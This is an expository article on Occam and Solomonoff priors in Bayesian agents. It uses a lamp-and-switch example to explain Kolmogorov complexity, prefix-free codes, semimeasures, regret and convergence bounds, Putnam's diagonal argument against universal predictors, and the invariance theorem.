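# Occam priors: weighting environment hypotheses by description length in Bayesian agents

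## Environment hypotheses, prior weights and description length

An Occam prior sets a Bayesian agent's starting probabilities by giving more probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. The agent then revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations come in. In the standard form, each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its starting probability. The name comes from William of Ockham, the fourteenth-century philosopher whose "razor" advises against assuming more than an explanation requires. The prior matters most when an agent begins with little knowledge and a very large set of possibilities, because the agent must then rely on its starting probabilities for much of what evidence would otherwise settle.

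Bayes' rule computes new probabilities from old ones, so a Bayesian agent has to start with a prior. Hutter (2007) notes in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that the axioms of probability do not specify how to choose it. Equal weights seem natural for two or three hypotheses, but they are impossible for an infinite list, because any fixed positive weight would give a total above one and weights of zero would give a total of zero. The weights therefore have to shrink toward zero along the list, and an Occam prior makes them shrink as description length increases.

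### Hypotheses and the mixture

An environment hypothesis is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation from the history of actions and observations so far. Any rewards the agent receives count as observations. The rule may come from an assumed mechanism, but it need not. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) use "model", "hypothesis" and "environment" interchangeably to mean a complete assignment of probabilities to observations. The lamp statement "The lamp follows its switch at least three times in four" is incomplete in this sense because it describes a whole set of hypotheses, and it gives no definite probability for the next observation until someone assigns weights to the members of the set.

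In the lamp example, the agent sets a switch up or down at each trial and looks at the lamp, which "follows" if it is on with the switch up and off with the switch down. The agent has three hypotheses. Under the steady rule, the lamp follows at every trial. Under the reversing rule, it follows through trial 20 and does the opposite from trial 21 onward. Under the coin rule, it lights with probability one half, whatever the position of the switch. Suppose that in some fixed language the steady rule takes 5 bits to state, the reversing rule 14 and the coin rule 3 (lengths invented for easy arithmetic). The prior weights, meaning the probabilities before any data, are then 2^−5, 2^−14 and 2^−3, or 1/32, 1/16,384 and 1/8.

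The agent predicts with all its hypotheses at once. Write w(ν) for the prior weight of a hypothesis ν, and ν(x) for the probability that ν gives to a history x of observations, taking the agent's actions as given. The mixture is the weighted average

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. Once the agent has observed x, Bayes' rule gives each hypothesis its posterior weight:

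w(ν | x) = w(ν) · ν(x) / ξ(x).

A hypothesis gains weight if it assigned the data more probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it assigned less. The update needs no probabilities for the agent's actions, since the agent chooses them and no hypothesis has to predict them. The divisor ξ(x) is the same for every hypothesis, so comparing two hypotheses requires only the ratio of their prior weights and the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to the data.

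Suppose the lamp follows its switch in eight consecutive trials. The steady rule and the reversing rule both assign this outcome probability 1, while the coin rule assigns it (1/2)^8, or 1/256. The table multiplies all weights by 16,384 to get whole numbers, and the shares treat the three rules as the only candidates.

| Rule | Length | Weight before | Share before | Probability of eight follows | Weight after | Share after |
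|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 3 bits | 2,048 | 80.0% | 1/256 | 8 | 1.5% |
| Steady | 5 bits | 512 | 20.0% | 1 | 512 | 98.3% |
| Reversing | 14 bits | 1 | 0.04% | 1 | 1 | 0.2% |

Before any data, the coin rule leads the steady rule by 4 to 1, or two bits. Each trial at which the lamp follows halves the coin rule's weight, which removes one bit of that lead. The two rules are therefore level after two such trials, and after eight the steady rule leads by 64 to 1. The agent then assigns a probability of about 99.2% to the lamp following at trial nine.

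The steady rule outweighs the reversing rule by 512 to 1 before the first trial and still does after the twentieth, because the two make identical predictions up to that point. At trial 21 their predictions conflict, and the prior alone decides how the agent generalises. It favours the steady rule because that rule is nine bits shorter. If this expectation is wrong and the lamp fails to follow, the steady rule's weight falls to zero and the reversing rule leads the coin rule by 1,024 to 1.

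Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence* introduces the subject with a philosophical puzzle about emeralds. All emeralds found so far fit the hypothesis "emeralds are green", but they fit "emeralds are green if found up to 2020 and blue thereafter" equally well. Nearly everyone prefers the first hypothesis, and one explanation is that its description is shorter. Hutter adds that this explanation is incomplete, because it also depends on the language in which one measures the length.

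Bayes' rule updates weights by multiplying them, so a hypothesis with a prior weight of zero keeps a weight of zero whatever the agent observes. An agent that may have to learn the reversing rule must therefore give it a positive prior weight. Rathmanner and Hutter connect this requirement with Epicurus, who held that one should keep every explanation that agrees with the observations. An Occam prior keeps all of these explanations and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions.

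### Programs as descriptions

The lamp example measured description lengths without specifying a language. Description length is definite only once the language is fixed, and the language must be able to express any hypothesis an agent might need. Descriptions are usually written as computer programs. English is unsuitable because nobody can say exactly which English sentences are complete descriptions.

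The formal model of a computer here is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936. It has a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape on which it reads and writes symbols one at a time. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can simulate any other machine, much as ordinary computers run software. A universal machine takes a coded description of the other machine, followed by that machine's input, and produces whatever that machine would have produced. It can therefore serve as a description language in which every computable object has a description, namely any program that prints it.

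The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine U print x and stop:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }.

Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate K with two numbers of a thousand digits each. One is a thousand 9s, which a single line of code with a loop can print. The other is random, so a program that prints it has to contain more or less the whole number. The first number therefore has a much lower K, even though both are equally long. Background information can also shorten a description. The conditional complexity K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine also receives y. If y is the random number itself, a short program can print the number by copying y.

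To apply K to hypotheses, one uses a program to list them and defines K(ν) as the complexity of ν's index in the list. A short program for that index amounts to a short program for computing the probabilities that ν assigns.

No program computes K. One can approximate K(x) from above by running all short programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one found so far that prints x. This length falls towards K(x) over time, but one cannot know in general how close it is, because a shorter program may still be running and no general method can determine whether it will ever finish.

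### Prefix-free codes and the sum of the weights

If every binary string named a hypothesis, weights of 2^−length would have an infinite sum. There are 2^n binary strings of length n, so giving each a weight of 2^−n would add 1 to the total for every length.

The remedy is a prefix-free code, in which no complete codeword is the beginning of another. Telephone numbers work this way. The exchange connects a call as soon as the caller has dialled a valid number, so a valid number cannot be the beginning of a longer one. If the steady rule has the codeword 00100, no other hypothesis may have a codeword that starts with 00100, so the reversing rule cannot be encoded as those five bits followed by an exception.

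Any set of strings can be made prefix-free by adding relatively few bits to each string. Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* gives the standard construction. The encoding starts with one 1 for each digit of the string's length in binary, then a 0, then that length, then the string itself. A five-bit string has length 101 in binary, which is three digits, so its encoding is 111, then 0, then 101, then the five bits. A machine reading from the left can count the 1s to determine how many digits the length has, then read the length to determine where the string ends. The encoding adds seven bits in this example, and for long strings the number of added bits grows only about as fast as twice the logarithm of the length.

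Counting shows why the weights cannot sum to more than one. Of the 16,384 binary strings of 14 bits, 2,048 begin with the coin rule's 3-bit codeword, 512 begin with the steady rule's 5-bit codeword, and one is the reversing rule's codeword. No string falls into two of these groups, because no codeword begins with another, so the groups together contain at most 16,384 strings. Dividing each group's size by 16,384 gives the weights 1/8, 1/32 and 1/16,384, which sum to about 0.156 and leave the rest for other hypotheses. The same argument works for codewords of any length. The general result, Kraft's inequality, is that the sum of 2^−length over all codewords in a prefix-free code is at most one.

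The definition of K for the universal prior accordingly requires a machine whose programs form a prefix-free set. Kraft's inequality then allows the choice

w(ν) = 2^−K(ν),

which is the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior after the American researcher Ray Solomonoff. Every hypothesis on the list has a positive weight, shorter ones have more, and the total does not exceed one. That the total may fall short of one does no harm to comparisons, which depend only on ratios.

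### Random programs

A second route leads to nearly the same place without mentioning hypotheses or their complexity. Take a universal machine that reads its input from left to right and prints output as it goes, never erasing anything. Feed it the results of fair coin tosses. Let M(x) be the probability that what it prints begins with x. A particular program of length ℓ turns up at the start of the random input with probability 2^−ℓ, so

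M(x) = Σ 2^−length(p),

where the sum runs over the programs p that print x, possibly followed by more, and that would no longer do so if one cut off their last bit. To predict, one divides: the probability that y comes next after x is M(xy)/M(x).

Rathmanner and Hutter derive the formula by treating all programs of some large length L as equally likely. A program of length ℓ can be padded to length L with meaningless bits in 2^(L−ℓ) ways, so it accounts for a fraction 2^−ℓ of the total. Short programs get more weight because they leave more bits free. The count of 14-bit strings for the lamp was a small case of this.

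The machine itself is deterministic, so the coin rule's randomness comes from the input. A program for the coin rule starts with three bits that mean "copy what comes next", and the machine then reads one fresh input bit for each trial. To print the pattern in which the lamp follows eight times, those eight bits must take particular values, so the full input is 11 bits long and has probability 2^−11. The steady rule needs only its 5 bits. The ratio is therefore 2^6, or 64 to 1, the same as Bayes' rule gave. In general, a hypothesis that involves chance behaves like a mixture of deterministic hypotheses, and programs that read random input provide that mixture.

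Roughly speaking, most of M(x) comes from the single shortest program whose output begins with x, which has length Km(x). Gács and Vitányi (2011) state in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* that −log M(x) is at most Km(x) and at least Km(x) − 2 log Km(x). Predicting from the shortest explanation is therefore close, though not identical, to predicting from all explanations weighted by length.

### Why semimeasures appear

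Some programs print a few symbols and then compute forever without printing any more. Imagine a 6-bit program that makes the lamp follow for ten trials and then falls silent. Its weight of 1/64 counts towards the history of ten follows and towards no history of eleven trials. The probabilities of the possible eleventh observations then add up to less than the probability of the first ten. An assignment of this kind is a semimeasure. For binary observations the condition is

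ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x),

where an ordinary probability measure would have an equals sign.

Such programs can't simply be excluded, because no algorithm can sort them from the rest. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains this with a diagonal argument. Suppose an algorithm could list all computable functions that give an answer for every input, as f₁, f₂ and so on. Then the function whose value at n is f_n(n) + 1 would also be computable and always give an answer, yet it would differ from every function on the list. So no algorithm can list all these functions, and for similar reasons none can list all the computable probability measures. The argument fails if the list can include functions that sometimes give no answer, because f_n(n) may then have no value to add one to.

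Leonid Levin widened the class of hypotheses to all semimeasures that an algorithm can approximate from below, meaning that the algorithm produces increasing estimates that converge to the true value. An algorithm can list this wider class, and the mixture over it, with weights 2^−K(ν), is itself a member. Each prediction is a ratio of two quantities that can only be approximated from below, so estimates of it may rise or fall as the computation continues.

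The meaning of the missing probability is disputed. Lang reads it as the chance that the universe ends at that point. Sterkenburg regards semimeasures mainly as a formal device for getting a class that contains its own mixture, and objects that if the end of the universe were worth predicting, one could have encoded it as an observation.

The two routes agree because M and ξ are both semimeasures in Levin's class. A mixture assigns any data x at least w(ν) times the probability that ν assigns, because the other terms of the sum cannot be negative. This property is called domination. Since M appears in the mixture ξ with some positive weight, ξ(x) is at least that weight times M(x). Conversely, some program makes the universal machine generate ξ from random input, so M(x) is at least a fixed fraction of ξ(x). M and ξ therefore differ by no more than a constant factor, whatever the data.

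The agreement covers the probabilities of histories but not the weights of individual hypotheses. In Lang's example, ν is the equal mixture of two hypotheses, ν₀ and ν₁. Giving all three a weight of one third produces exactly the same predictions as giving ν₀ and ν₁ one half each and ν zero, so an observer could not infer the weighting from the predictions. If the weight of a hypothesis is the chance that a random program encodes it, a hypothesis can also have a large weight because very many long programs encode it, even if no short one does.

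Sterkenburg draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same freedom. One can obtain the whole family of universal mixtures with other computable weights in place of 2^−K, or with a random source other than fair coin tosses, and the link between probability and length is no longer visible in those constructions. For any prior, one can also design a code that gives each hypothesis a length of about −log₂ of its weight, so every prior is an Occam prior in some language. The claim that a prior favours simplicity therefore has content only if something other than the prior fixes the language. Changing the universal machine shifts each K by no more than a constant, but the shift may be large.

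### The penalty that comes from the data

Statisticians often say that Bayesian methods contain an automatic Occam's razor, by which they usually mean an effect of the marginal likelihood rather than a prior on description length. The effect arises when they compare families of hypotheses with adjustable parameters. A family's marginal likelihood is the probability it gives to the data, averaged over its parameter values and weighted by their prior within the family. A flexible family has to spread its probability over many outcomes, so each one gets less.

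In the lamp example, suppose the flexible family has the lamp follow with an unknown probability θ that is the same at each trial, with all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand. By a formula that Hutter takes from Bayes and Laplace, the family assigns probability a! b! / (a + b + 1)! to a particular sequence with a follows and b failures. For eight follows and no failures, this is 1/9. The steady rule assigns the same data probability 1, so it ends with nine times the family's weight even if the two began with equal weights. If the lamp had followed six times out of eight, in some particular order, the steady rule would have been refuted, and the flexible family would have assigned that sequence probability 1/252, slightly more than the coin rule's 1/256.

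This factor of nine comes from the data, not from description length, and it grows with more data, reaching 100 to 1 after 99 follows. The prior weight is applied once, at the start, and doesn't change. For an agent with an Occam prior, the two effects multiply.

The marginal likelihood does not favor the steady rule over the reversing rule. The reversing rule has no adjustable parameter, and both rules gave the eight follows probability 1. Suppose instead that the trial at which the lamp reverses is a parameter, with the values 1 to 512 equally likely. The data rule out the first eight values, so the marginal likelihood of this family of rules is 504/512, and the steady rule's is less than 2% higher. Flexibility lowers a family's marginal likelihood only slightly when the observations rule out few of its parameter values.

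To know what an Occam prior implies about a kind of event, one has to add up the weights of all the hypotheses that lead to it. Suppose that stating the reversing family takes 5 bits, the same as the steady rule, and that naming the trial of the reversal takes 9 more. Each reversing rule then takes 14 bits and has 1/512 of the steady rule's weight, but the 512 reversing rules together weigh as much as the steady rule. The agent would therefore consider a reversal at trial 21 very unlikely, but a reversal at some time before trial 513 about as likely as not.

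### Early history

The flexible family has another defect, which prompted the first modern work on simplicity and prior probability. After the lamp has followed eight times, the family gives a probability of 9/10 that it will follow on the next trial, but only 9/1,009, less than 1%, that it will follow on all of the next thousand. The value θ = 1, at which the lamp always follows, is a single point in a continuum and has a prior weight of zero, so no amount of evidence can raise its probability. The British philosopher C. D. Broad pointed out in 1918 that under such assumptions a general law hardly ever becomes probable, although scientists accept such laws after examining a tiny fraction of the cases.

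Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys replied in a series of papers between 1919 and 1923 that scientists can learn general laws only if simple laws have a positive prior probability. They observed that the laws physicists can write as equations of finite length can be listed from simple to complex, with probabilities that can decrease along the list so that they add up to one. This was an Occam prior in outline, but it lacked a general measure of simplicity, which came only with the theory of computation.

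Solomonoff had attended Rudolf Carnap's lectures on probability at the University of Chicago. Gács and Vitányi report that at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on artificial intelligence, he raised the problem of continuing a sequence from its first part with John McCarthy. McCarthy suggested that if a machine produced the first part and kept going, the rest of its output might be accepted as a reasonable extrapolation. They got no further at the time. In a 1960 technical report, Solomonoff proposed that a sequence whose shortest binary description has n digits should have probability 2^−n, with programs for a general-purpose computer as the descriptions. These probabilities add up to infinity over all sequences, so he multiplied each by a factor that shrank with the length of the sequence.

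*A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) gives the fuller version. It presents several models of induction, including the Bayesian scheme in which the lengths of inputs to a universal machine determine the prior probabilities. Solomonoff notes in the abstract that the paper contains few rigorous results. Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, calls complexity a side product of Solomonoff's approach to induction. Andrei Kolmogorov, working in Moscow on questions about information and randomness, independently developed the same notion of complexity in 1963 and 1964, and Gregory Chaitin also arrived at it. The notion came to be named after Kolmogorov, though he drew attention to Solomonoff's work by citing it from 1968 onward.

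Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, made the theory rigorous around 1970. He found Solomonoff's informal papers difficult to read and built his own framework, using machines that never erase their output and the class of semimeasures described above. Solomonoff welcomed the framework but disliked that his universal probability had turned out to be a semimeasure, and he kept arguing for a version rescaled to sum to one. Even so, his 1978 theorem that the predictions of M converge to the true probabilities in any computable environment relied on domination, which Levin had proved for the whole class.

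## Proofs about prediction

The strongest results about Occam priors concern an agent that only predicts and whose forecasts don't affect what it observes. In the lamp example, someone else would set the switch, and the agent would only forecast whether the lamp follows. Hutter notes in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* that the results hold for any such sequence of outside inputs. Nearly all of these results rest on domination, ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x).

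### The regret bound

Log loss scores a forecast by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, so a probability of 1/2 costs one bit and a probability of 1/1,024 costs ten. The probabilities of successive observations multiply to give the probability of the whole history, so the mixture's losses add up to −log₂ ξ(x). Its regret against a hypothesis ν is this total minus the total loss of ν. Domination bounds the regret in two lines:

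regret = −log₂ ξ(x) + log₂ ν(x) = log₂ [ν(x) / ξ(x)]

≤ log₂ [ν(x) / (w(ν) · ν(x))] = −log₂ w(ν).

Under the universal prior w(ν) is 2^−K(ν), so the regret is at most K(ν) bits.

Suppose the three lamp rules are the only candidates and the lamp follows at every trial. The steady rule starts with a prior probability of 20%, so the agent's total log loss never exceeds −log₂ 0.2, or 2.32 bits. The agent gives the lamp a 60% probability of following at the first trial, for a loss of 0.74 bits. After eight trials, its total loss is 2.30 bits.

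If the true environment takes 1,000 bits to describe, the agent loses at most 1,000 bits more in total than a predictor that knew the environment from the start. Over a million steps, that averages at most 0.001 bit per step.

The derivation assumes nothing about where the data come from, so the bound holds for every individual sequence and against any competitor ν in the class, true or false. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes such a bound as a distribution-free frequentist guarantee for a method that is formally Bayesian. The guarantee is relative, so low regret against the best hypothesis in the class is worth little if they all predict the data badly. A specialized predictor can also do better than the universal predictor on the sequences it suits. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that a machine that always predicts zeros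 loses nothing on a sequence of zeros, while the universal predictor loses something. The bound also depends on the universal machine that defines K, and a poor choice of machine can make it arbitrarily large.

### Convergence to the true probabilities

A stronger conclusion follows if the data really do come from a hypothesis μ in the class. The expected regret against μ is then a sum with one term for each step. Each term is the expected logarithm of the ratio between μ's probability for the next observation and the mixture's, a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In natural logarithms, this is never smaller than the squared difference between the two forecasts, summed over the possible observations. The total squared error therefore obeys the same bound:

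Σ over steps t of E[ Σ over a of (μ(a | past) − ξ(a | past))² ] ≤ K(μ) · ln 2.

Here E is the average over histories drawn from μ, a ranges over the possible next observations, and ln 2 converts bits to natural units. Solomonoff proved this theorem for binary sequences in 1978. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) states it for any finite set of possible observations. Because the infinite sum of squares has a finite total, its terms must shrink to zero, so the agent's probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1.

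For a 1,000-bit environment, the total is at most 693. With two possible observations, a forecast that is off by 0.1 contributes 0.02, so the expected number of steps at which the forecast is off by more than 0.1 is below 34,700, even in an endless run. The number could be higher in an unlucky history, but Hutter gives a further bound showing that large excesses are rare. For a closely related measure of error, the chance that the total exceeds its bound by more than c is at most e^(−c/2), so the chance of exceeding it by more than 20 is below 1 in 20,000.

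The theorem concerns forecasts and does not guarantee that the agent identifies the true hypothesis. Two hypotheses can agree on everything the agent ever sees even if one is badly wrong about what would have happened if someone had set the switch differently.

### Counting mistakes

Suppose the agent predicts the outcome it considers most probable at each step. In a deterministic environment, a mistake means that the mixture assigned the actual outcome a probability of at most one half, which adds at least one bit to the total log loss. That total is at most K(μ) bits, so the agent makes at most K(μ) mistakes, however long it runs.

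Hutter shows that no predictor can improve on this upper bound on mistakes in general. The example is a class of 2^n binary sequences, one for each possible pattern of the first n symbols. For any predictor, some sequence in the class differs from the prediction at each of the first n steps, so the predictor makes n mistakes. If each sequence has weight 2^−n, the upper bound is also n.

The bound on mistakes is weaker when the environment is stochastic. If a predictor that uses the true distribution μ makes E mistakes on average, the mixture makes at most S + √(4ES + S²) more on average, where S is the total squared error and is at most K(μ) ln 2. For example, if the predictor using μ is wrong 100,000 times in a million steps and the environment takes 1,000 bits to describe, the mixture makes at most about 17,400 additional mistakes on average. The excess can grow without limit because a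 tiny error in a probability near one half can change which outcome the mixture predicts. But it grows no faster than the square root of E, so it becomes a negligible share of all mistakes as E grows.

Hutter also applies this result to a gambling game. In each round a dealer throws one of two dice, chosen by a fixed rule. One die has four white faces and two black, and the other has two white and four black. The player stakes $3 and receives $5 for naming the right colour. Someone who knows the rule earns a third of a dollar per round on average. A player who bets using the universal prior has a positive expected profit after at most about 229 rounds for each bit in the description of the game. If that description takes 20 bits, the player may need up to about 4,600 rounds. The number is large because the average profit per round is small compared with the random variation in winnings.

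### How much the weights matter

Raising a hypothesis's weight lowers its regret bound, but the weights can sum to at most one, so raising some means lowering others. Hutter proves that no prior that a short program can approximate from below improves on the universal weights by more than a constant number of bits in any environment.

The proof turns a rival prior v into a code with codewords of about −log₂ v(ν) bits. If an algorithm can approximate v from below, a program consisting of a description of v followed by the codeword for ν identifies ν. K(ν) cannot exceed the length of that program, so

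K(ν) ≤ −log₂ v(ν) + K(v) + constant.

Replacing a rival prior v with the universal prior therefore raises the regret bound by at most K(v) bits plus the constant. For example, v might put half its weight on a single 1,000-bit hypothesis, which gives it a regret bound of one bit if that hypothesis is true. But describing v requires describing the hypothesis, so K(v) is also about 1,000 bits.

Hutter reads the result as a justification of Occam's razor, but adds that it is "more of a bootstrap argument". The theorem compares the universal weights only with priors that have short programs, and it covers only hypotheses that an algorithm can approximate. Both restrictions already favour simplicity. The universal weights are the best general-purpose choice among simple priors, but the theorem gives no reason to expect them to do well in the actual world.

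A different optimality property, Pareto optimality, holds for every mixture with positive weights, whether or not they follow description length. Under squared error or expected loss, no predictor does at least as well as the mixture in every environment and better in one. The weights limit how much a predictor can improve on the mixture in one environment by doing worse in another. If it accepts one extra unit of loss in environment λ, it can reduce its loss in environment η by at most w(λ)/w(η) units. Under description-length weights, if λ takes 10 bits to state and η takes 30, one extra unit of loss in λ might allow a reduction of up to about a million units in η, while one extra unit in η would allow a reduction of at most about a millionth of a unit in λ.

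Convergence likewise requires only positive weights. Sterkenburg derives it from a theorem David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, and the derivation places no condition on how the weights relate to length. If the reversing rule had 512 times the steady rule's weight instead of the opposite, the agent would still learn either rule. Description length affects only how much prediction error the agent accumulates while learning. *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds* (2026) makes a similar separation for average regret per step. The rate of convergence stays the same, but the constant in the bound may be extremely large unless the source has low Kolmogorov complexity. These proofs therefore do not settle whether simplicity explains the predictor's success.

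### When the errors come

A bound on total error does not limit when the errors occur. Suppose the reversing rule is true. Its initial share among the three lamp rules is 1/2,561, so the theorem allows the agent to lose up to 11.32 bits. The agent loses 2.32 of them by trial 20, mostly in the first few trials, while the coin rule is still a serious candidate. At trial 21 it gives the actual outcome a probability of about 0.2% and loses another 9 bits at once. If an important decision depends on the forecast for trial 21, a low average loss over a million trials does not make that forecast any better. Hutter acknowledges that, after a fixed number of observations, the total bounds give no guarantee about the next one.

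Guarantees for single steps are much weaker. After n identical observations, the universal predictor M gives a change at the next step a probability of about 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor. This is below 1/n for most n, but it is higher when n has an unusually short description. An agent that has seen the sun rise every day would therefore assign a higher probability to its failing to rise on day 2^20, or 1,048,576, than on an ordinary day of similar size. Hutter finds this odd but not absurd, since people expected software to fail on 1 January 2000. Because these probabilities have a finite sum, large spikes must be rare.

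Another bound accounts for what the agent has already learned. After n observations x, the expected future error is at most (K(μ | x) + K(n)) · ln 2, up to a constant. Hutter's example is an environment that shows the same picture forever, where the picture takes a million bits to describe. The original bound allows about a million errors. After the picture has appeared once, the data contain all of it, and describing the environment takes only a few more bits, which mean "repeat this". The bound on future error therefore falls to a small constant. It stays high if the environment will change at a distant, arbitrary trial that the data give no hint of, because the bits that specify the trial remain in K(μ | x) until the change happens.

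The agent cannot work out how much of its permitted loss remains, because it does not know μ, and K is uncomputable in any case. Someone who already has a program for μ can use that program's length as an upper bound on K(μ), but an agent that is still learning has no such program. Even if it has made almost no errors so far, most of its permitted loss may still be ahead of it.

### Environments outside the class

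The convergence theorem assumes that the class contains the true environment. Hutter considers this a mild assumption for the universal class, because finding an uncomputable physical process would overturn the version of the Church–Turing thesis on which a Turing machine can compute whatever nature does. Sterkenburg replies that the claim is still an assumption about the world, and a hard one to evaluate. He cites the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that, as far as he knew, the limits on what statisticians can compute do not apply to nature.

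Some guarantees still hold when μ is outside the class. Hutter shows that if the class contains a hypothesis whose expected total loss never exceeds μ's by more than c, the bound for that hypothesis applies with c added. The universal predictor also does nearly as well as any computable mixture with a short description, even when the truth is uncomputable. For example, if a coin's bias is an uncomputable number, a mixture over all possible biases learns it with an excess loss of about half the logarithm of the number of tosses, or roughly 10 bits for a million tosses, plus a constant. The universal predictor adds at most a further constant to that loss. These results require some hypothesis or computable mixture that predicts the data well. Without one, the agent has only its regret bound, which may compare it with a poor predictor.

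### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963, Hilary Putnam published an objection to Carnap's inductive logic, which aimed to give formal rules for how evidence supports hypotheses. The objection applies to every proposed universal predictor. Putnam argued that a universal method should eventually detect every computable pattern and should itself be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it. He then proved that no method can meet both requirements. Sterkenburg gives a simplified version of the proof, which runs as follows.

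1. Take any computable predictor p.
2. Compute the probability that p gives to a 1 as the first symbol. If it is above one half, make the first symbol 0; otherwise, make it 1.
3. Show p the sequence so far, compute its next forecast, and choose the next symbol by the same rule. Continue in this way for ever.
4. The resulting sequence is computable, because a program for it needs only a copy of p and a few lines of instructions.
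5. At every step p gave the actual symbol a probability of at most one half. It therefore loses at least one bit per step, and its forecasts never converge to the correct symbols.

An engineer could produce such a sequence by wiring a lamp to a copy of the predictor p so that the lamp does the opposite of each forecast. The sequence is no more complex than p, apart from a constant, so a computable predictor that can learn every sequence of up to 1,000 bits of complexity must itself take about 1,000 bits or more to describe. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, observes that powerful computable methods such as the Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm can learn some complex sequences but not others.

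The diagonal argument also shows that the universal predictor M is not computable. Leike and Hutter (2015) put this in terms of domination in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. If M were computable, the diagonal sequence built from it would be a computable environment with some positive weight w. By construction, M would give the first t symbols a probability of at most 2^−t, but domination requires at least w. If w were 2^−1,000, these bounds would conflict at step 1,001.

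### A predictor computable only in the limit

Leike and Hutter proved that M's forecasts, which are ratios of its probabilities, fail Putnam's second requirement even if it is relaxed to accept any predictor whose forecasts an algorithm can approximate from below. Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. M had seemed to meet the relaxed requirement because it belongs to Levin's class.

Suppose an algorithm could approximate the predictor's forecasts from below. The sequence of all 1s is computable, so after enough 1s the predictor must give another 1 a probability above one half. The algorithm's estimates never exceed the true probability, so an estimate above one half proves that the true probability is also above one half. A search through longer and longer runs of 1s will therefore find such a point in finite time. We put a 0 there and continue with 1s. The sequence with a single 0 is also computable,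 so a second search will find a place for a second 0. Repeating this forever gives a computable sequence, because every search finishes. But the predictor gave 1 a probability above one half before each of the infinitely many 0s, so its forecasts fail to converge on a computable sequence, which contradicts the convergence theorem.

The forecasts are still computable in the limit. Leike and Hutter compare the approximation to an anytime algorithm, which gives a provisional answer whenever it is stopped. The answers converge to the true forecast, but nobody can tell how long that will take. Solomonoff's rescaled version, whose probabilities add up to one, is also computable only in the limit. For some universal machines, removing the programs that eventually stop producing output leaves probabilities that are not computable even in the limit.

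Sterkenburg points out that anyone using such a predictor has to issue a forecast at some point, and so must decide when to stop the approximation. If a computable rule makes that decision, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's diagonal argument shows that it is not universal. If no computable rule makes it, the forecaster cannot really obtain the forecasts. Counting every limit-computable predictor as a possible method does not help, because the diagonal argument can then be repeated using a machine that can tell which programs halt. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. He adds that anyone willing to give up computability altogether could use a plain mixture over the computable measures, which converges equally well and involves no semimeasures.

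Solomonoff defended his theory as a "gold standard" that practical systems could approximate. Sterkenburg finds this advice nearly empty, because any computable approximation loses the universal convergence that made the standard attractive, and any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and resource limits. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, stresses that successive approximations to the ideal predictor need not get closer at each step. Sterkenburg thinks designers do better to ask which restrictive assumptions a learning method makes and where they are appropriate.

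Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, show that if a predictor's expected log loss on data drawn from the universal mixture is within η bits of the best possible, its total squared error in an environment of complexity K can be of order K + η · 2^K. For example, a history might have probability 2^−30 under the mixture, about one in a billion. If the predictor gives 50/50 forecasts for the next million steps after that history, its expected loss rises by less than 0.001 bit, because the history almost never occurs. But in a deterministic environment where the history always occurs, the predictor does no better than chance for those million steps.

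Averaged over environments drawn from the prior, however, the extra squared error is only of order η. This partly supports the gold-standard view, since a good approximation keeps most of the ideal predictor's performance in environments with high prior probability. The average gives little weight to complex environments, so it can be small even when the predictor fails badly in one of them. Li and Teng also cover the cases in between. If the environments an agent meets come from a different distribution that gives none of them more than C times its prior probability, the average error is at most of order log C + Cη.

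## How the weights change with the description language

The steady rule outweighed the reversing rule because it was nine bits shorter in one language, but another language can make the reversing rule shorter. Call the original machine U and build a second machine, V. If V's input starts with 0, V runs the reversing rule. If it starts with 1, V passes the rest of the input to U. V can run everything that U can, so it is universal too. On V the reversing rule takes 1 bit, the coin rule 4 and the steady rule 6, so the reversing rule has 32 times the steady rule's weight. Suppose two agents, one using U and the other V, both see the lamp follow its switch for twenty trials. Although both have Occam priors, the agent using V gives a 97% probability that the lamp will fail to follow at trial 21, while the agent using U gives 0.2%.

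### The invariance theorem

A theorem limits how far two languages can disagree. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses a translator program. Because U is universal, some fixed string t makes it imitate V, so that U(tp) = V(p) for every program p. Let p be the shortest program that prints x on V. If U receives t followed by p, it prints x as well, so

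K_U(x) ≤ length(t) + K_V(x).

V is also universal, so a translator t′ in the other direction gives the same inequality with U and V exchanged. The constant c is the length of the longer translator, so it depends on the two machines but not on x.

Solomonoff made this argument in 1964 and called t the "translation instructions", as Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) recount in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* Because of the theorem, textbooks commonly write K without naming a machine, as do *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026).

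The theorem implies that the choice between U and V matters little for an agent that predicts over a long period. Putting t in front of any program for V makes it a program for U, so the universal predictor based on U gives every history at least 2^−length(t) times the probability that the predictor based on V gives it. If t has 200 bits, using U instead of V adds at most 200 bits to the agent's total log loss, however long it runs.

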